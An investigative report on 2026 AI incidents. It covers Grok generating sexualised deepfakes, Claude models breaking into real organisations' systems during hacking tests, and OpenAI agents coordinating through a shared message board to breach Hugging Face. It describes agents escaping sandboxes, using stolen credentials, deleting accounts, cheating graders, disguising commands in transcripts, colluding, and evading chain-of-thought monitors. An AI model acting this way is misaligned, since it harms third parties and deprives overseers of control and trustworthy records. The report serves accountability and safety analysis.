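*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the reporters that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. X's usual filter compared uploads with a database of known illegal images, so it would not automatically catch a newly edited one. The safety teams also had trouble finding out who to contact at xAI.

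From the spring of 2025 onward, one person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If this one worker's recollection is even roughly right, xAI had direct evidence of the behavior more than six months before the scandal. The public also had evidence from a June 2025 post on X about Grok complying with requests to undress women, which drew more than 27 million views.

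Most of these accounts come from anonymous former staff speaking after the scandal, so hindsight may have influenced them. But Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* summarized interviews that former employees gave to Business Insider before the feature's release. Workers who labeled data for xAI said they had come across sexual material involving minors, which Grok itself had generated on rare occasions. They had instructions to flag it and keep it out of future training. xAI therefore had a procedure for such material and presumably knew that Grok could produce it.

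Few people at xAI could act on any of this. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the company's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Herald Business, summarizing an article in The Information, gives about six for late 2025. The team may have grown, or the two publications may have counted differently. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving, just before the editing feature arrived.

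Musk, meanwhile, was pressing staff to make Grok more popular and promoting a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to it. Average daily downloads of the Grok app from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period of December.

### Restrictions, investigations and lawsuits

X first responded at the start of January by warning that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). On January 9 it limited the feature to paying users. On January 14 it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying ones.

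The restrictions did not fully cover the separate Grok app, where the Post found that Americans could still make such images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and on January 16 ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began an investigation on January 12. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and set aside, for now, whether children could see pornography there. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible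 fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but as of the October update the regulator had not issued even provisional findings.

Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company denied liability in a British lawmaker's suit over fake images of her. A proposed class action by women in the United States is also going ahead.

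Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, alleging that the companies had misled consumers about their safeguards. X replied that it prohibits such images, that users deliberately got around its protections, and that it has since tightened them (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). On December 1 New Mexico, which had already won large awards against Meta, sued Musk personally along with his companies. It alleges that they ignored years of warnings, some from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). No court has ruled on the states' claims.

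The European Commission's case deals most directly with what the company checked before release. In September 2025, three months before the image feature appeared, the Commission asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes an investigation opened on January 26. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's features and sent it a report on those risks beforehand. The investigation was still open as of early December.

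## Anthropic's Claude models and the break-ins found in 2026

xAI told the public little about how it had tested Grok. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published hundreds of pages about its tests in 2026 and attached warnings to its assurances. It still missed a serious problem. During security exercises that year, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The earliest break-in happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

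### Best-aligned and riskiest

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026, calls the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". It adds in the same paragraph that the model likely poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to ...".

Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An expert guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients follow the expert to more dangerous places. Similarly, a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, and people supervise it less because it usually works. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

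Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered these errors tolerable for Mythos Preview but said the same rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released a more capable model, Mythos 5, to vetted partners and Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, to the public. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5's behavior "slightly behind Mythos Preview", about level with Claude Opus 4.8's and better than every other earlier Claude model's. It added that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals".

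A ranking is easier to check than a claim that a model is honest, since anyone with access can give two models the same test, though the result may depend on which test they use.

### How the behavioral audits worked

Anthropic drew on many kinds of evidence for these judgments, including training records, staff feedback and outside testing. The broadest was an automated behavioral audit, which worked as follows:

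1. Staff compiled a list of scenarios, most of them handwritten. There were about 1,150 for Mythos Preview and 1,450 for Mythos 5, covering attempts at misuse, opportunities to misbehave and ordinary work.
2. An investigator model put the tested model into each scenario. It played the user, invented tools and their output, and could rewind a conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the tested model worked on a real but isolated computer.
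3. A judge model read each session and scored the behavior on several dozen measures, such as deception and recklessness.
4. Anthropic averaged the scores and compared them with those of earlier models.

Two investigators each ran every scenario, for a total of about 2,300 sessions with Mythos Preview and 2,900 with Mythos 5. Unlike the polite simulated user in Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, Anthropic's investigators tried to provoke bad behavior. One of the investigators also had reduced guardrails.

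Anthropic cautioned that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. The scores also can't cover situations that the scenarios leave out, such as long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic had said in April were hard to imitate in its audits.

Early versions of Mythos Preview had already misbehaved in such sessions. Some obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a sandbox and notify a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, but did not catch the worst of this behavior.

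Anthropic reported milder signs for Mythos 5. While monitoring internal use, the company found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case the model bypassed a network block after writing in its reasoning that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls". In the audit, Mythos 5 was also slightly worse than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on reckless use of tools.

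### The four break-ins

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard way to measure hacking ability. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. But the exercises ran in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular, and a misconfiguration had left a connection open without either company knowing.

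| Model and date | Why it went beyond its target | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, January | It had accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outside organization's machine, changed its settings and read one person's information | It used up its allotted amount of text |
| Opus 4.7, four runs, apparently April | It could not find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
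| Mythos 5, date not given | It was looking for an indirect way into its target | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model, apparently June | Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered one company's systems | It recognized a real company and stopped |

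Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic tried to contact the three organizations in the incidents it found first. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### What was already on file

Anthropic began looking for break-ins by Claude on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three of the four incidents the next day. It acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

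The speed of the search suggests that Anthropic could have found the incidents much earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's August 31 update, explains that the company's monitoring work had focused on how staff used its models and had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

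The evidence about Opus 4.6 came before Anthropic's published assessment of the model. The run took place in January, and METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, dates Anthropic's sabotage risk report to February 11.

The order is less certain for the other released models. Anthropic dated the earliest of the first three incidents to April, which probably means the Opus 4.7 runs, and gave no date for the Mythos 5 run. It wrote that all the incidents occurred in evaluations "we regularly run before release". The transcripts were therefore probably in its records when it published each model's system card, but the phrase describes the type of evaluation and doesn't prove when a particular run took place. The internal research model had no system card, and its reasoning mentions June 2026 as the current date.

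Even if the Mythos 5 run came after June 9, Anthropic had the January transcript when it ranked Mythos 5. The transcript could have shown Anthropic that its exercises were open to the internet and that a Claude model would use the connection against outsiders, though it involved an older model and so could not have shown how Mythos 5 would behave. Closing the connection then would probably have prevented the later break-ins.

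Robbie Miller's email at Uber and the complaint on Microsoft's forum were internal signals written as warnings, whereas nobody at Anthropic seems to have read these transcripts before July. Hindsight bias is less of a concern here because the transcripts showed the models entering companies' systems, rather than one ambiguous worry among hundreds.

The first search also missed the January incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic did not discover it until August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

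This is reassuring, though it depends on how well Claude recognizes such cases. When Anthropic tested an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The large search did pick out the Mythos 5 run, so it was evidently harder to mislead.

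### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On July 30 Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). It argued that the models had been told they were offline and so had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It was also reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped when it recognized a real company.

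Anthropic disclosed the evidence against this view. It reported that Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that the internet was simulated. It also said that the lengths the model went to were less than ideal. By August 31, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behavior.

On September 9 Anthropic identified those problems as biased reasoning and recklessness. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

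Several experiments led it to change its mind about Mythos 5:

- **Evidence out of context.** Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time. They judged 79% to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.
- **Clearer clues.** Anthropic reran the moment before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.
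- **An unambiguous statement.** When the output stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.
- **A reminder of the rules.** A message restating which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

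The experiment with clearer clues is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had acted as it did because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior, but the clearer clues did not. Telling the model outright that its targets were real did change its behavior, so it was not indifferent to whether they were real. It seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop, when a careful person would have stopped at a serious doubt.

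Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs of unstated doubts about the simulation, but considered the evidence inconclusive. A more ordinary explanation for part of the bias is that many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, so a model that is unsure may have learned to assume it is in one.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In response to follow-up questions, it claimed to be authorized 75% of the time, but it always conceded that it wasn't when asked who had authorized it. A firm note forbidding access stopped its attacks completely.

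The later tests also gave Anthropic less reason to be reassured by its newest model. When researchers reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but the original outcome may well have been lucky.

Anthropic corrected its own explanation within six weeks and published the experiments that undermined it, unlike Uber after its car ran a red light. That counts in Anthropic's favor, but anyone who read only the July post would have formed too favorable a view of the models.

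### Testing the June ranking again

Anthropic then built simulations resembling the incidents and ran eight models through them. One simulation was a security exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Others were coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
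|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| **Mythos 5** | **82%** | **59%** |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In June, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 and ahead of the first three models in the table, but Mythos 5 behaved far worse than all four in the security exercise. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, much less often than Mythos 5 but no less often than Opus 4.6 or 4.7.

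The percentages probably overstate how often the models would do this in real use, because the investigator was trying to provoke them. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic is wary of using these results to rank its models precisely.

Another new test fits the June ranking better. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, worse than Mythos Preview at about 2.4 but better than the older models, which averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Whether Mythos 5 was better aligned than its predecessors therefore depends on which situations are considered. The April claim about Mythos Preview is still largely untested in this respect, because that model was not involved in any of the four incidents and is not in the comparison above.

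Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". More sessions of the same kind would probably not have helped. Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs under conditions like those of the incidents, although the first search found only six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A few sessions of the right scenario could have revealed the problem, but Anthropic had never tested a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

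Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one with early versions of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company was unsure of the quality of these tasks and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It trained the other version without them, and employees found that version much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released this second version and later called leaving out the tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

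OpenAI had made a similar choice with the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. In June Anthropic published a hint of its own tradeoff. It had asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment findings, and according to that review, staff had expected some of the setbacks as a consequence of improving the model in other ways. The review did not describe the decisions behind the tradeoff, so readers could not judge them.

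### How far the test conditions excuse the models

The models were running without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public products. Anthropic found that Fable 5's security filters would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. This is partly because the filters react to the instructions for a hacking exercise, before the model has done anything. When Anthropic tested the filters on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40%. A separate safeguard in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents.

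This defense is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anthropic gives its vetted partners Mythos 5 without the security filters, so the model's own judgment matters more for them.

Anthropic had also given the models false information about the internet, had not told them which systems were off limits, and in the January run had given Opus 4.6 a command for giving up that did not work. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times. In a rerun that offered a clear way to end the task, the internal research model gave up every time. Anthropic now requires testers to confirm that an exercise can be solved and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

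Anthropic had disclosed milder forms of both faults, including that early versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials. Its June warning that Mythos 5 was sometimes reckless was correct. But few readers would have taken it to mean that the model might spend hours attacking strangers' computers, and Anthropic did not expect behavior this severe either.

### The British institute's incident

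The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' security filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

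By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of a single sustained effort.

In that effort, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

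In this incident, AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, which makes it harder to blame the behavior on models being told that there was no internet. Some of AISI's prompts were faulty and led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

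Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents in its four incidents, but the case also limits how reassuring that finding is. In AISI's tests, one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and another offered to collaborate with agents working on the same task. Anthropic had not yet analyzed those transcripts when it published its September assessment.

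Almost everything known about the four break-ins comes from Anthropic. In September it announced an agreement for METR to investigate them independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees would be free to share confidential information with it. METR could then establish whether the Mythos 5 run took place before Anthropic published its ranking on June 9.

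## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic searched for break-ins by Claude because OpenAI had just disclosed a larger one. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant them to take a hacking test inside a sandbox and did not learn what they had done until July 20.

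OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, but nobody put the parts together.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.6

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) described the safeguards built for the launch as "our most robust yet". The company made the same claim in its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and said it had spent multiple weeks looking for weaknesses.

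These safeguards mainly protect against people who want dangerous help. They include classifiers, which are programs that detect and block harmful answers. The fuller July 9 version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. But OpenAI switches the classifiers off when it measures how well a model can hack, so they offered no protection during the July test.

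OpenAI was more cautious about how the model itself behaved. It reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, "though absolute rates remain low". In one case, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. In another case, it searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine to keep a job running. OpenAI advised people to supervise the model on long coding tasks.

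Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the "low" rate at about 1 in 400 internal coding tasks, counting only actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object. At that rate, a developer who gave Sol 20 tasks a day would see one such action about every four working weeks. The figure comes from simulated use inside OpenAI. The company also uses this method to forecast misbehavior in ChatGPT, and it warned that the figure doesn't directly measure what customers would see.

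METR also tested Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made Sol's capability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

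METR was nevertheless reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It credited the company's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models, but cautioned that this kind of test could not confirm how well the monitoring would work in future. On June 26, the day of the preview, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests took administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI did not discover this until July 5.

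### The released model and the internal one

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used the model, and the company had published no system card for it. The June assurances can therefore be checked only against Sol's behavior.

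Sol's agents used other people's exposed credentials, copied private test data into a public dataset, and ran commands on a Hugging Face server using a method another agent had already worked out. OpenAI had warned in the system card that Sol sometimes used credentials without permission, so only the severity of the behavior was surprising. Few readers would have taken "low" rates of unrequested actions to include joining an attack on another company.

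OpenAI had also rated Sol's hacking ability "High", one level below "Critical", partly because Sol had been unable to carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts thought the break-in showed that OpenAI's models had reached the critical level. That may be right about the internal model, but it is less clear for Sol, which had help from other agents and failed when it tried to extend its access on the server.

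The nearest thing to a public assurance about OpenAI's internal models is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which the company published on July 20, the day before it disclosed the break-in. It describes a long-running internal model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post results on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and restored access. The company wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since.

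OpenAI has not said how this model relates to the one that drove the break-in. If the two models are different, the statement may have been accurate. But in the first hours of that day, the company's security staff were removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's sandboxes did not give these agents direct access to the internet. To let the agents install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages and stores copies. Many agents shared one installation of Artifactory, which could reach the internet, so they could use it to leave each other notes and to get out of their sandboxes.

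OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report published on August 26. On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a file it could not download, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. By May 26 some had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using what they had read there.

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was, what it concluded or whom it told.

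Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated research run used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's website. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time. But OpenAI's agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the break-in.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which a model receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

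The agents kept going, and late on July 4 their traffic caused an Artifactory outage. Responders investigated on July 5 and found an unauthorized user account and other signs that agents had taken administrator control. OpenAI shut down the compromised system, built a new one, revoked the login the agents had shared and blocked the flaw they had used. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet by 12:06 a.m. UTC on July 8, about three hours after the start of the first restarted run that outside investigators later examined.

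### The break-in and its discovery

Rebuilding Artifactory had erased the message board, but an agent started another on the evening of July 8. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day agents used such credentials and flaws they had found in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single server to administrator-level control over several parts of the company's infrastructure.

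By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

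Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. Agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems had triggered the alert, and staff discovered the attack on Hugging Face while investigating. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

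When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the July 19 alert, which came almost eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI might never have found the connection by itself if the agents had left its own systems alone. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, since its investigators had found the network address of OpenAI's Artifactory.

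### What 1,200 agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior on its premises for six days. Two were from METR and one was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on the board were taking part.

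Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a grader worked so that they could fool it. The agents had read the published description of the test and believed that this grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had found the answers properly. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any ExploitGym task.

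They were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it, so the attack could not have improved their scores. (The July system card describes ExploitGym scores that do depend on such a check, so OpenAI may have used a different procedure for its published results.)

The test had another serious fault. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the technical report, that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of these were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board.

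Poor test design explains why the agents started looking for another way to succeed, but it doesn't excuse what they did next. Claude Mythos 5 mostly reasoned that its targets were simulated, whereas many of OpenAI's agents recognized that they were attacking a real company without permission. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. Another hesitated over the harm but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part.

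Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read so much text. It was one of the models they were investigating, so they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so almost everything known about how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI.

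### Why nobody put the warnings together

| What staff saw | Who saw it | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: message board activity and forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | OpenAI has not said |
| June 27: network scanning by agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | Security responders and staff on call | As no reason to stop the test |
| July 5: administrator control of Artifactory | Incident responders and their leaders | As a security flaw to repair before resuming tests |
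| Probably by late June: a long-running model escaping its sandbox | Staff overseeing that model's internal use | As a reason to pause access to that model and add safeguards |

OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. But the company's security responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI needed a record connecting the June alert to the July outage, or a rule requiring on-call staff to report such a discovery to their leaders, rather than a new detector.

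The July 5 repair also addressed how the agents had gained control of Artifactory, but not why they had tried. Fixing a flaw can be enough if the company does it before an intruder returns, but OpenAI then gave a new group of agents the same test, including the tasks no model had solved. Many of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. In some training tasks, OpenAI's system had also rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. The new agents soon found other flaws in Artifactory.

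Staff who saw only one of these signals had some excuse. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and a security team presumably investigates many network scans that turn out to be harmless. On June 27 it may have been reasonable to think that the agents were doing their assigned work a little too broadly.

The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of a system they were only supposed to download from. If "several weeks" in its July 20 post has its usual meaning, OpenAI had also seen another internal model break out of a sandbox. It could have concluded that the agents would probably try again, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have lost some time and some test results by waiting until someone had worked out why the agents did it.

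OpenAI judged itself slightly differently in the two documents it published on August 26. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have".

### Whether OpenAI's safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI argues that the incident does not reflect how its models behave for customers, because the test ran without several protections its products have. It also says its newer monitoring would have caught the agents in time. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

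The classifiers would probably have blocked the hacking tasks at the start, as Anthropic's filters would have in most of its incidents. This matters for customers, but OpenAI could not have blocked those tasks while measuring how well its models hack.

OpenAI also tested how often a model would compromise systems outside its task when it had the standing instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. That reduction would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. As a crude estimate, it would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent both found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first method of extracting data from the company's servers. However, seven agents would have had far less help from each other.

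OpenAI's most important claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". In this kind of monitoring, a second model checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not run them on these tests.

Such a monitor would probably have noticed something, because the agents openly discussed cheating and unauthorized access in their reasoning across more than a thousand transcripts. The monitor would have needed to catch only one of these transcripts early enough.

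But OpenAI made this claim after investigating the incident, and for that investigation it had adjusted its monitors to catch the kinds of behavior the agents had shown. It has not said how much of that adjustment went into the system it now uses, or how many false alarms the system raises. A monitor tuned on one attack should do well when tested on the same attack, so a good result is weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

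The agents had also begun to tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made it appear that it ran one command when it had run another. These were small, obvious trials. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it gave the investigators. The agents did not tamper with their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would still have had plenty of evidence.

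In October, METR reported on a separate three-week test of the monitoring OpenAI was using as of July 21. It found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. These findings give outsiders a reason to want the August system tested too, though they don't refute a claim about that system.

Even a perfect monitor can only alert staff, and OpenAI's staff had received an alert on June 27. They correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts addresses this problem better than the monitor does. Responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule will help only if staff don't dismiss an alert because the agent is taking a hacking test.

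### A training pause, a shelved model and a resignation

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on July 25. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical level of hacking ability.

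OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has put stronger barriers between its sandboxes and the internet, and is setting clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. During training, it is also rewarding models for recognizing that a task is broken and stopping safely.

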